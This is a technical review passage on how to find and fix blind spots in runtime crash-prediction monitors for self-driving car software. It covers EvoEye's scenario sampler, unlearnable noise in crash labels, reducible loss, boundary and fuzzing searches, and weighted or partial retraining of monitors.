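If the car crashes in 20% of runs, a monitor that gives the correct score of 0.2 has an average error of 0.32. At a 50% crash rate, a correct score has an average error of 0.5. More training can't reduce these errors without making the monitor less accurate. In the 20% case, a monitor that gave a score of 0 would have a lower average error of 0.2, even though it would miss every crash. EvoEye's score therefore penalizes a correct estimate of a moderate risk.

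Discarding flaky scenarios gives cleaner labels but is a poor solution, because a monitor should learn that a situation is risky when small differences decide between a crash and a near miss. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky and left them out of its dataset. A deterministic simulator would not remove all the randomness, because some of it can come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of an elevator controller that plans with a genetic algorithm, a search method that relies on random changes.

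In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) measured how much harm unlearnable errors can do when training image classifiers. At each training step, they drew a large batch of images at random and trained on the tenth that a selection rule ranked highest. One rule picked the images with the highest loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Another picked those with the highest "reducible loss", a measure designed to ignore noise. In some tests, they gave 10% of the images random labels. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, and on Clothing-1M, a set of clothing pictures from the web with many wrong labels.

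| | Highest loss | Uniform sampling | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| **CIFAR-10, 10% random labels** | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| **CIFAR-100** | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| **CIFAR-100, 10% random labels** | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| **Clothing-1M** | 65% | 70% | 72% |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, selecting the images with the largest errors beat uniform sampling by three percentage points. When 10% of the labels were random, it did far worse, because most of the images it selected were mislabelled. A sampler for driving scenarios would probably be affected less if it drew some of its scenarios from across the whole space, as EvoEye's sampler does and the CIFAR-10 one did not.

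Uncertainty has the same problem. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a model's predictions are most uncertain in the noisiest regions, even if the model has already learned how those regions behave. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on four datasets of questions about images, and found that the methods generally did no better than choosing questions at random. The methods tended to choose questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the picture or knowing what a car's emblem stood for. When the researchers removed such questions from the pool, active learning began to help.

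The evidence on disagreement is mixed. In a test on images of handwritten digits, *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) found that a score based on prediction error stayed high where the outcome was random. Disagreement among the models fell almost to zero once they had seen enough examples, probably because they had all settled on the same prediction. But in Karamcheti and colleagues' study, one of the methods that chose unlearnable questions used disagreement between randomly thinned versions of a single network. Separate models may disagree less about noise than these versions did, but they still need enough data to converge, and a few hundred runs may not be enough.

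### Scoring what can still be learned

The reducible loss in the table compares the current model with a second model that trained on separate, held-out data:

$$\text{reducible loss} = L_{\text{current}} - L_{\text{held-out}}$$

Each $L$ is one model's loss on the same example. Suppose a crash is unpredictable and both monitors give it a risk score of 0.2. Each has a loss of $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, so the reducible loss is zero. If the current monitor gives another crash 0.05 and the second monitor gives it 0.8, their losses are 3.00 and 0.22. The reducible loss is then 2.78, which shows that a monitor can learn to predict this crash.

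*No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that the method requires extra compute to train the second model and to make additional predictions with both models. Both steps take little compute for a monitor that needs only a few milliseconds per frame. Simulating the held-out runs would take the most. Mindermann and colleagues needed no extra data because they split the training set in half, trained a small model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Developers could split their runs the same way.

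Reducible loss has a serious drawback for finding blind spots. If neither monitor has trained on a certain kind of crash, both will miss it, and the difference between their losses will be close to zero, so a new blind spot will be treated as noise. Mindermann and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method skips unusual examples, which matter little for average accuracy, but for a safety monitor an unusual crash may be the most important thing to find. Reducible loss is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep searching a region that already has several runs than for finding new regions.

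Recent improvement is another sign that an error is learnable. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019) trained simulated walkers on terrain with adjustable parameters. Its method sampled terrain more often from regions where the walker's results had recently changed the most. Results change little where the walker has mastered the terrain or cannot cross it, so the method spends less time on both. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) notes that results can also change without real progress, for instance when an agent repeats a skill it already has in a task it has not seen for a while.

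Random differences between runs can also look like progress. Monitor developers can avoid this by scoring the same recorded run before and after retraining, which EvoEye already does with all its runs. But if the run was part of the training data, its score may fall only because the monitor has memorized it. Holding back a few runs in each region from training and tracking the monitor's error on those would give a fairer measure.

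A third approach, from research on driving policies, is to favour scenarios that the policy handles only some of the time. If $p$ is now the policy's success rate on a scenario, the scenario's "learnability" is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) compared this score and six others with uniform sampling, using recorded traffic scenes in which the policy controlled many vehicles at once.

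No sampling score was best at every scale. With 1,000 training scenes, score-based sampling reached a 99% success rate on new scenes a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling and cut training time by 77%. The score most like EvoEye's, which measured how far a policy's results differed from its own predictions, was one of the weaker ones at this scale and beat uniform sampling only slightly. With 80,000 scenes, learnability reduced the number of steps needed by 72%, but a simple preference for crowded scenes did just as well.

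Choosing scenarios that cause failures can work as well as choosing them for learnability if every scenario is solvable. *No Regrets* (2024) trained agents to navigate mazes and other simulated spaces. A score based on the failure rate worked as well as learnability when only solvable levels were allowed, but did poorly without that restriction because it favoured levels that no agent could solve. All the methods had similar average success rates, so the choice of score mattered mainly on the hardest levels.

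Mei and colleagues filtered out unsolvable scenarios and favored those likely to cause failures. For the filter, they trained their scenario generator to avoid crashes that a rule-based expert driver could not prevent, which reduced the share of unsolvable scenarios from 4% to 0.1%. With random sampling, the filter lowered the policy's crash rate in normal traffic from 16.0% to 14.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. When they also sampled scenarios according to the predicted chance of failure, the crash rate fell to 11.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from targeting likely failures, although the filter may have made this targeting safe.

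These methods need changes before they can guide a search for a monitor's errors. A filter for driving policies removes crashes that no driver could avoid, but a monitor can often predict such crashes, so its filter should instead remove crashes that can't be predicted from its signals. Learnability doesn't transfer directly either. A policy that succeeds in half its attempts shows that success is possible, but if a scenario crashes in half its runs purely by chance, the monitor can't do better than a risk score of 0.5, and a sampler that favoured such scenarios would select for noise.

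Developers could measure the noise and subtract it. Reruns of a high-scoring scenario give an estimate of its crash probability $p$. For a frame before the runs diverge, the average squared error of a risk score $s$ is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = p(1-p) + (s-p)^2$$

The first term of the result, $p(1-p)$, is noise, and a better monitor could remove the second, $(s-p)^2$. If a scenario crashes in 20% of its runs and the monitor gives it a risk score of 0.9, the average squared error is 0.65, of which 0.16 is noise and 0.49 is removable. With a risk score of 0.2, only the noise is left, and the sampler can switch to other scenarios.

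Rerunning a scenario doesn't show whether the monitor lacks information it needs. A crash with a car that Apollo never detects may happen in every rerun, which makes the monitor's error look entirely learnable. To check, developers could train a second monitor on the vehicles' true positions from the simulator. If that monitor predicts the crash and FusionMonitor still can't after training on similar runs, the likely remedy is better perception. Until perception improves, the crash should stay in the test set, because FusionMonitor would miss it on the road too.

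## Choosing the next scenario to simulate

A sampler guided by earlier errors has to divide its runs between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation draws scenarios close to runs with large errors, which can show how far a known blind spot extends. Exploration draws scenarios from the rest of the space and can find blind spots that no earlier run has reached.

### EvoEye's sampler

Cheng and colleagues call their sampler BlindSpotEvolver. It chooses each new scenario in five steps:

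1. Pick one of the earlier runs at random, with the same chance for each. Its scenario, $x$, is the seed.
2. Find the seed's neighbours, which are the earlier runs whose scenarios lie within a set radius. The radius is 20% of each parameter's range.
3. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of the error scores in that neighbourhood, and add them to get the region's potential.
4. Turn the potential into a probability $p(x)$.
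5. With probability $p(x)$, draw the new scenario uniformly from the neighbourhood. Otherwise, draw it uniformly from the whole space.

If $S(x)$ is the set of earlier runs in the neighbourhood, including the seed, and $\bar f$ is the error score after rescaling, the potential $q(x)$ is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{|S(x)|}\sum_{x_j \in S(x)} \bar f(x_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|S(x)|}\sum_{x_j \in S(x)} \big(\bar f(x_j) - \mu(x)\big)^2}, \qquad q(x) = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)$$

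A high mean indicates that the monitor is wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A high standard deviation indicates that small changes to the scenario change the error a lot, so more mistakes may be close by.

Cheng and colleagues have published two versions of step 4. One compares the seed's potential with the highest potential of any earlier run:

$$p(x) = \frac{q(x) + \epsilon}{\max_j q(x_j) + \epsilon}$$

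Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The other version discounts the potential of crowded neighbourhoods, where more runs would add little, and keeps $p(x)$ between 0.15 and 0.85. The upper limit guarantees some exploration even when the seed lies in the worst known region. The lower limit makes the sampler also search around seeds that the monitor predicted perfectly, in case a blind spot is nearby.

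The version with limits runs five rounds of ten scenarios. The version without limits has six hours of simulation and retrains the monitor after every 20 runs. After each retraining, both versions rescore all earlier runs with the retrained monitor, so a region loses its potential once the monitor has learned it.

### How much of the search is local

The figures below were calculated from the published formulas and are not results from EvoEye. Developers should check them against the released code before relying on them, because the published description doesn't specify one constant or define the distance between two scenarios.

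In the worked example above, a highway crash that the monitor missed completely had an error score of 0.10. If that run is the seed and has no neighbours, the standard deviation is zero, and the version with limits gives a 0.185 chance of a nearby draw. If all seeds were like this one, about 9 of the 50 simulations would be nearby draws and the other 41 would be uniform draws.

In the version without limits, the average share of local draws equals the average potential divided by the highest potential. If the average is 0.10 and the highest is 0.50, 20% of the draws are local. A single run with a potential of 0.80, which a flaky scenario could easily produce, would lower that share to 12.5%, even if the run had nothing to do with the other blind spots.

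Neighbours are rare at first because the scenario spaces have many parameters. If the neighbourhood is a box that reaches 20% of each parameter's range in either direction, it spans at most 40% of each range. In the 20-parameter highway space, the box therefore covers at most $0.4^{20}$ of the volume, or about one part in 100 million. The chance that any two of the 107 initial highway runs are neighbours is less than one in 100,000. In the 10-parameter intersection space, the box covers at most about one part in 10,000, and the 177 initial runs would contain about 0.5 neighbouring pairs on average.

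Until the sampler has made some local draws, the potential of nearly every region is the score of a single run, which is too little data for the standard deviation and the crowding discount to add much. Enlarging the box wouldn't help much. To contain even one of the 107 highway runs on average, it would have to extend about 40% of each range in either direction, and it would then include scenarios that have little in common with the seed.

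A better remedy might be to measure distance using only the parameters that matter most. With three parameters, a box of the original width covers 6.4% of the space and would contain about seven of the 107 runs. The developers would need to identify those parameters, for example by expert judgement or by analysing the first runs, and a wrong choice could treat different situations as similar. They could instead use a fixed number of nearest runs, however far away they are.

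Choosing the seed at random weakens the targeting further. Each highway run has only a 1 in 107 chance of being the first seed, and this chance falls as new runs join the pool. If a particular missed crash has a 0.185 chance of a nearby draw when it is the seed, the probability that the sampler makes at least one nearby draw from it in 50 simulations is about 7%. If the chance of a nearby draw is at its upper limit of 0.85, the probability is only 28%.

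Choosing seeds from the ten highest-scoring runs would raise the 7% to about 61% if the missed crash stayed among the ten. It might drop out, because the plain error score can rank a missed crash below a harmless safe run. Favouring high scores also makes the search more likely to get stuck on errors that retraining can't remove. Developers should therefore fix the score before making the sampler greedier.

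The size of a local step also matters. A nearby draw changes every parameter by up to 20% of its range, and by 10% on average. If a blind spot depends on three parameters and extends 5% of the range either side of the seed in each, a nearby draw lands in it with probability $(0.05/0.20)^3$, or 1.6%. This is about sixteen times the chance of a uniform draw, but most local draws would still miss. Reducing the radius from 20% to 10% would raise the chance to 12.5%, but the draws would reveal less about wider blind spots. A sampler could mix large and small steps instead of using one radius.

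### Searching for crashes instead

Other search methods differ mainly in how many runs they need and what they are best at finding.

| Method | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampling near large errors** | An error score for each earlier run | Small budgets and no reliable model of where errors occur |
| **Genetic search for crashes** | A measure of how close each run came to a crash | Crashes are too rare for uniform sampling to supply |
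| **Gaussian-process boundary search** | Few parameters, and errors with a regular pattern | Mapping the edge of a known blind spot |
| **Hazard-boundary search** | Many runs in each neighbourhood | Deciding when a back-up function should take over |
| **Reinforcement-learning search** | Control of other road users during the run, and many runs | Failures that depend on a sequence of moves |
| **Filtering candidates** | Enough past runs to train a predictor | Slow simulations |

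A genetic search simulates a population of scenarios, keeps those that score best, and combines and alters their parameters to produce the next generation. AVFuzzer, which Cheng and colleagues use for comparison, searches for crashes this way. According to *DriveFuzz* (2022), a paper on a competing tool of the same name, AVFuzzer changes the paths of two vehicles near the self-driving car and favours scenarios in which the car gets closer to them.

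This can leave the search stuck at a near miss if every small change widens the gap again. AVFuzzer restarts to escape, but *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) found that after a restart, AVFuzzer discovers new paths about as efficiently as random testing. AVFuzzer also looks only for collisions between vehicles. *DriveFuzz* reproduced all five crash scenarios that AVFuzzer found, and argued that AVFuzzer's design would miss 26 of the 34 faults that DriveFuzz uncovered. Both criticisms come from developers of rival tools, but the narrow goal is clear from AVFuzzer's method itself.

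Crash search is most useful when crashes are scarce. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) cites a test in which AVFuzzer averaged 50 failures per 1,000 simulations. In EvoEye's highway space, about a third of the initial runs ended in a crash without any search. These figures come from different systems and scenarios, so they don't show which method is better. But a developer who already has as many crashes as in the highway space gains little from a tool that finds more. It is harder to find the crashes that the monitor misses. A genetic algorithm could do this too if it selected scenarios by the monitor's error instead of by distance.

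A reinforcement-learning search trains a program to control the other road users moment by moment and rewards it when something goes wrong. Naziri and Stocco describe earlier work that used this approach, and a related form of tree search, to find collisions. Reinforcement learning suits failures that need a particular sequence of moves, such as a driver who starts to change lanes, hesitates and then continues. EvoEye's parameters are fixed before the run starts and can't represent that hesitation. However, a reinforcement-learning program would probably need far more than 50 runs to learn anything, and it would have to keep relearning as retraining the monitor changed which scenarios it got wrong.

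### Searching for a boundary

The edge of a blind spot is where the monitor goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. Developers can find this edge to learn how large the blind spot is. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2023) describes the general problem as finding, as quickly as possible, all the regions where a function lies above or below a threshold. The paper's method also limits the distance travelled between measurements, which matters for a moving air-quality sensor but not for a simulator that can jump to any scenario.

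A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function from a limited number of measurements. For each untested scenario, it gives an estimate $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ that expresses how unsure the estimate is. If developers count the monitor as wrong when its error score exceeds a threshold $t$, the probability that the model has put a scenario on the wrong side is

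$$P_{\text{wrong side}}(x) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m(x) - t|}{s(x)}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A simple strategy is to simulate the scenario with the highest such probability. If the threshold is 0.30, a scenario with an estimated error of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a 16% chance of being on the wrong side. One with an estimate of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30 has a 25% chance, so the sampler would run it first despite its lower estimated error. The formula balances exploration and exploitation without a separate setting for each.

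*Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) uses a Gaussian process to classify scenarios and locate the boundary of what an automated vehicle can handle. For a monitor, rather than a driving system, the two classes would be correct and incorrect predictions.

Sorting scenarios into classes may work better than estimating their error scores, because the score can jump. A small change in speed can turn a near miss, in which every frame counts as safe, into a crash, in which the last 59 frames count as unsafe. If a monitor gave the last 59 frames of a 590-frame run a risk score of 0.1 and the rest a score of zero, its error would be 0.01 in the near miss and 0.09 in the crash. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) found that classification was better than regression at locating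 the boundaries where a simulator's output jumped, although regression is more efficient on smooth problems.

The main obstacle is the number of parameters. A Gaussian process makes useful predictions only near scenarios already simulated, and 107 runs cover little of a 20-parameter space. Elsewhere, its estimates return to the overall average, and the search becomes little better than uniform sampling. A boundary search therefore makes more sense once a first search has found a blind spot and developers have narrowed it down to a few parameters. They also have to refit the Gaussian process after every round, because retraining the monitor moves the boundary.

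Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, looked for a different boundary, between conditions that are mostly safe and conditions that can lead to a hazard. They wanted to base a monitor on it. Their search evolves two populations, one of scenarios and one of invented outputs for a component such as the object detector. Each simulation pairs a scenario with a set of these outputs, for example a pedestrian whose detected position moves steadily from one place to another. Because the outputs don't come from a particular detector, the results could also help to monitor future detectors.

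Their method doesn't assume that a region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It estimates the share of unsafe runs around a point $x$ and looks for places where that share is close to a chosen threshold, $p_{\text{th}}$. If the confidence interval for the share runs from $l$ to $u$, the fitness of the point is

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \frac{\max\big(|u - p_{\text{th}}|,\ |l - p_{\text{th}}|\big)}{\max\big(p_{\text{th}},\ 1 - p_{\text{th}}\big)}$$

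Lower fitness values are better. With a threshold of 5% and a 95% confidence interval, a neighbourhood with one unsafe run out of 20 has a fitness of about 0.20. With ten unsafe runs out of 200, the share is the same but the interval is narrower, so the fitness improves to 0.04. Crowded neighbourhoods therefore score better under this formula, whereas EvoEye discounts them. Sharifi and colleagues want to be confident about where the boundary lies, while Cheng and colleagues want new examples for training.

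In tests with CARLA and the Pylot driving system, the two-population search found more distinct boundary regions than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm. Developers could adapt it to a monitor by replacing the share of unsafe runs with the share of runs in which the monitor was wrong. The adapted search would handle flaky scenarios well, since the method already works with proportions. But 200 runs in one neighbourhood is nearly twice EvoEye's whole initial training set for the highway, so this approach is better for a final safety assessment than for early rounds of training.

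### Filtering candidates before simulation

Generating a scenario takes almost no time, but simulating one can take minutes. EvoEye's 107 initial highway runs took six hours, or more than three minutes each. A sampler could therefore generate thousands of candidates, use a fast model to predict which ones the monitor will get wrong, and simulate only those.

Searches for driving failures already use models to choose which scenarios to simulate. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) introduced AutoFuzz, which trains a classifier on past runs and discards candidates that seem unlikely to produce a new kind of traffic violation. It found 10% to 39% more distinct violations per scenario type than the best competing method. *SimADFuzz* (2024) ranks scenarios with a model that predicts violations from how the traffic develops over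 time, and is more likely to alter the vehicles closest to the self-driving car. It found 32 more violations than AVFuzzer and 27 more than DriveFuzz. The ranking model may account for only part of this gain, which comes from both techniques combined.

Even a mediocre filter can help. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate scenarios are in a blind spot, and the filter flags six of them along with 5% of the other 990, or about 56 candidates in total. Simulating 50 of the flagged candidates would produce about five runs in the blind spot, compared with an average of 0.5 if the 50 were sampled uniformly from all 1,000.

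Such a filter is hard to build for a monitor's errors. FusionMonitor can't evaluate a candidate before Apollo has driven it, so the filter would have to work from the scenario's parameters. It would also have to be trained on runs in which the monitor was wrong, and there may be only a handful of those early on. A filter trained on missed cut-ins won't necessarily flag a scenario in which the monitor would miss a crash with a braking car. Developers should run a share of candidates unfiltered to find blind spots that the filter misses and to check how many candidates it rejects by mistake.

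### Using a monitor to find driving failures

Developers can also use a failure predictor to find mistakes in the driving system, rather than using driving scenarios to find mistakes in the monitor. Naziri and Stocco built a tool called Foresee to do this. It starts from simulations that ended safely and looks for moments when a small change might have caused a crash.

Foresee first replays the recorded positions, speeds and steering angles. It picks out vehicles that came within 10 metres of the self-driving car and pedestrians that came within 50, then checks whether their paths crossed the car's. If they didn't, it slightly alters the car's speed and turning rate to see whether the new path would come within two metres of them. It ranks the resulting moments by risk and cuts a clip around each of the top few, with three or five seconds on either side. Finally, it runs four variations of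 each clip, swapping the nearest road user for another model or changing its steering.

Naziri and Stocco used CARLA to test the driving systems InterFuser on 103 failure-free routes and Transfuser on 111. They compared clips chosen using Foresee's predictions with clips chosen at random and clips chosen by SelfOracle, the anomaly detector that flags unfamiliar camera images. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with ten-second clips and up to four moments per route.

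| | Random moments | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **InterFuser** | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| **Transfuser** | 21 | 23 | 28 |

Across both driving systems, Foresee found 122 collisions in about 1,800 short simulations, 38% more than SelfOracle and more than twice as many as random selection. The advantage over random selection was large with InterFuser, where SelfOracle found almost twice as many collisions and Foresee almost three times as many, but small with Transfuser.

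Foresee does better partly because it considers where vehicles are heading as well as how close they are. When the researchers took nearby road users in order of appearance instead of ranking them, they found only 30 collisions with InterFuser. With Transfuser, this simpler method found 34, slightly more than Foresee, but it needed clips around 384 moments, compared with 179 for Foresee.

To measure how many collisions Foresee missed, an exhaustive search tried every second of the InterFuser routes and found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, which is 40% of the collisions in about a tenth of the time. Foresee also exposed 31 failures on InterFuser routes where DriveFuzz had found none, nearly as many as the 33 that DriveFuzz had found itself.

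The tool also worked with Apollo, where 144 tests produced 25 collisions and five cases in which the car got stuck. Most of the collisions were with roadside objects such as walls and poles. When another vehicle moved into its lane, Apollo swerved sharply, wobbled from side to side and eventually left the road. A monitor that checked only for other vehicles on a crossing path could miss this kind of crash, so these scenarios might make good seeds for a search like EvoEye's.

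However, a search guided by a monitor's warnings is a poor way to find the failures that monitor misses, because it concentrates on situations the monitor already flags. Foresee missed about 60% of the collisions in the exhaustive InterFuser search. Some of those were near moments that it ranked fifth or lower, but others may have been near moments that it didn't flag as risky at all. Someone testing the monitor would start with the second group.

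## Retraining the monitor on the new runs

New runs improve the monitor only after developers retrain it on them. In the version of EvoEye's sampler that limits the chance of a nearby draw, Cheng and colleagues retrain the monitor after every ten new runs. They use all the runs collected so far, including the initial ones, and then recompute every run's error score with the retrained monitor.

### Keeping the error scores up to date

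A run's error score depends on the monitor, so it goes out of date when the monitor changes. Suppose three runs in a neighbourhood scored 0.30 before retraining and two new runs score 0.05 afterwards. If nobody recomputes the old scores, the neighbourhood has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.12. This version of the sampler calculates potential as the standard deviation plus half the mean, before the discount for crowding, which gives 0.22. If the retrained monitor would score all five runs at 0.05, the correct potential is 0.025. With stale scores, the sampler would keep returning to a region that the monitor has already learned, partly because the gap between old and new scores raises the standard deviation, as the edge of a blind spot would.

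Stale scores also hide new mistakes. Retraining can make the monitor worse on a run it used to predict well, and the old score would not show this.

Developers can recompute the scores without new simulations by feeding the recorded messages to the new version. At 6.26 milliseconds per frame, the 63,191 frames of the initial highway training set take less than seven minutes, about as long as simulating two more scenarios.

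If the monitor has memorized some of its training runs, their new scores will be too low, and the region's potential will fall too early. Developers could avoid this by splitting the runs into five groups and training five extra monitors, each on all but one group. Each run's score would then come from the monitor that had not trained on it. This would take little compute for such a small network.

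EvoEye's published algorithm passes the previous monitor to the training step, which suggests that training continues from the old weights instead of starting again. Over five rounds, the monitor would then train on the initial runs in six sessions and on the last ten runs in only one. To check whether this matters, developers could train another monitor from scratch on the final dataset and compare the two.

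### Choosing scenarios and weighting examples

Developers can use the monitor's error to choose which scenarios to simulate, or to decide how much each recorded example counts in training. Choosing scenarios produces new data, while weighting only changes the influence of existing data and so can't correct a blind spot that no run has reached. Cheng and colleagues use the error to choose scenarios and give every frame the same weight in the loss.

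Even without extra weights, training responds most to the frames with the largest errors. FusionMonitor's last step converts a number $z$ into a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. For the binary cross-entropy loss $\ell$ and a frame with label $y$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = s - y$$

An unsafe frame with a risk score of 0.05 therefore pushes its score up with a strength of 0.95, while a safe frame with a score of 0.02 pushes its score down with a strength of 0.02. This strength, $|s-y|$, is the same quantity that EvoEye averages to get a run's error score.

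A missed crash can still have too little influence because it contributes so few frames. Its 59 unsafe frames would have a combined push of about 56. If the 61,244 safe frames in the initial highway set had an average risk score of 0.02, their combined push would be about 1,200 in the other direction. Most of those safe frames look nothing like the crash and have little effect on its score, but the similar ones could outweigh it. Giving missed crashes extra weight would help in that case, but it would also add weight to crashes that nobody could have predicted, so the earlier warnings about unlearnable errors apply to weighting too.

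### Stocco and Tonella's weighted retraining

Car makers already collect data that they could use for retraining. According to the 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, companies commonly store huge numbers of frames while a system is running, then label them and retrain their models. Labelling is expensive because it is often manual.

*Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2022) presents a way to retrain a monitor without manual labels. Stocco and Tonella started with SelfOracle's autoencoder, which warns when it reconstructs a camera image badly. An autoencoder needs no labels because the correct output is the input image itself. They tested the method on three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator, where the steering network DAVE-2 drove with no other traffic.

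The original monitor raised many false alarms even in the sunny weather it had trained on. Stocco and Tonella put this down to an unbalanced training set, in which some parts of the track appeared too rarely for the autoencoder to learn them. DAVE-2 coped with these parts, so the researchers could use its driving to identify the mistakes. They counted a frame as a likely false alarm if its reconstruction error was above the warning threshold but the driving looked sound by one of two measures:

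- **Lateral deviation** is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The limit was 1.5 metres on two tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrower third one.
- **Model uncertainty** is how much DAVE-2's steering predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. The researchers made 128 predictions for each image and measured their variance.

They then retrained the autoencoder with a weighted loss:

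$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(x_i, \hat{x}_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between an image $x_i$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}_i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error for that image. An image with an error of 400 therefore counts four times as much as one with an error of 100.

The researchers compared this with rebalancing, a method from their earlier work that discards some of the well-reconstructed images and adds copies of the likely false alarms. In one of their examples, it would cut the well-reconstructed frames from 2,314 to 1,157 and double the likely false alarms from 26 to 52. The table shows results, averaged over the three tracks, for an autoencoder that compresses each image to 16 numbers and is trained with the variational autoencoder (VAE) loss, which also keeps the codes of similar images close together. The researchers selected the likely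 false alarms by lateral deviation.

| | Before retraining | Rebalancing | Weighted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely false alarms in sunny weather** | 149 | 9 | 3 |
| **Precision** | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| **Recall** | 73% | 90% | 91% |
| **F1** | 69% | 88% | 89% |

The last three rows come from tests in which rain grew heavier until the car crashed or left the road, and the monitor had to warn in the three seconds before that. The retrained monitor gave fewer false alarms without missing more failures, whereas simply raising the threshold would have made it miss more.

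Weighting itself contributed little to the improvement in F1, since rebalancing did almost as well. When the same autoencoder was trained with a plain pixel-by-pixel loss, F1 was 89% with rebalancing and 86% with weighting. Weighting reduced false alarms more consistently. In one test with a two-number code, rebalancing increased them from 91 to 114, while weighting reduced them to 88. Stocco and Tonella don't report a comparison with ordinary retraining on the same images, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

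Weighted retraining also helped less when the code was smaller. With two numbers per image instead of 16, it reduced likely false alarms only from 143 to 58. A monitor too simple to represent the ordinary road will keep making mistakes about it, however developers weight the examples.

Stocco and Tonella (2020) had earlier tested a simpler version on one track in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, retraining the monitor with extra copies of the likely false alarms. False alarms fell from 65 to 1 in sunny weather and from 143 to 13 in light rain. The monitor still detected both failures that occurred in the rain, but two failures are too few to show that retraining did not reduce its recall.

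Both papers reuse data from driving and don't search for new scenarios. They also correct only false alarms. An autoencoder of this kind trains on normal images, so unlike EvoEye's monitor, it can't learn directly from a crash it missed.

Because the method uses the car's behaviour to select training images, it treats an image as normal if DAVE-2 happens to drive safely through a situation that should have caused an alarm. After retraining, the monitor may fail to raise an alarm in a similar situation where the car does not drive safely. Stocco and Tonella did not observe this in their experiments, but they list it as an open problem.

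### Updating only part of the monitor

More recent work on robots suggests that developers may not need to retrain the whole monitor. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, studied monitors for robot arms whose controllers are neural networks that follow written instructions. Their method keeps most of the monitor fixed and refits its last layer after each run, using only whether the run succeeded. Leaving out two minor terms, the new weights $\theta$ minimize

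$$\sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{c \in k}\left(y_k - \theta^\top z_c\right)^2 + a\,\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The label $y_k$ is 1 if run $k$ failed, $n_k$ is the number of predictions in that run, and $z_c$ is the output of the fixed layers for prediction $c$. Dividing by $n_k$ gives each run the same total weight, so that longer runs don't dominate. The last term keeps the weights close to their original values, $\bar\theta$, until enough new outcomes arrive to justify a change.

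Jadhav and colleagues tested this on 434 recorded runs of four controllers on real robot arms. Partway through each sequence, the robot switched to another task and another version of its controller, without notice to the monitor. After the switch, the original monitor had an average AUROC of 0.536, close to guessing. Retraining on all past runs every 20 runs, the method most like EvoEye's, raised it to 0.625. A monitor trained from scratch starting at the switch scored 0.613, and one with its last layer refitted scored 0.656.

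The refitted monitor was no better than the original in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the original. Before the switch, when there was nothing new to learn, refitting lowered the average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56. The monitors had trained on only ten runs, which may have made them unusually sensitive to refitting.

For EvoEye, it would be useful to compare full retraining with refitting only the last layer, which takes less compute. However, the last layer can only recombine the features that earlier layers extract. If recognizing a missed crash depends on a pattern those features don't capture, the developers have to retrain the earlier layers as well.

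### How retraining can go wrong

Retraining may make the monitor worse at what it used to predict well, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This is most likely when developers train only on the newest runs. Cheng and colleagues reduce the risk by training on all the accumulated data. An overall score can hide forgetting. If a retrained monitor catches three new crashes in the test set but misses three that it used to catch, its recall for crashes is unchanged. Developers should compare the old and retrained monitors crash by crash, using a test set that includes crashes the old monitor caught.

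Stocco and Tonella measured forgetting by how much the reconstruction error changed on images that the autoencoder had originally rebuilt well. For the 16-number model in the table, the average change was 42 with rebalancing and 34 with weighting. Their measure includes changes in either direction, so an image that the autoencoder now rebuilds better also counts as forgetting. A measure for EvoEye should count only the runs on which the monitor got worse.

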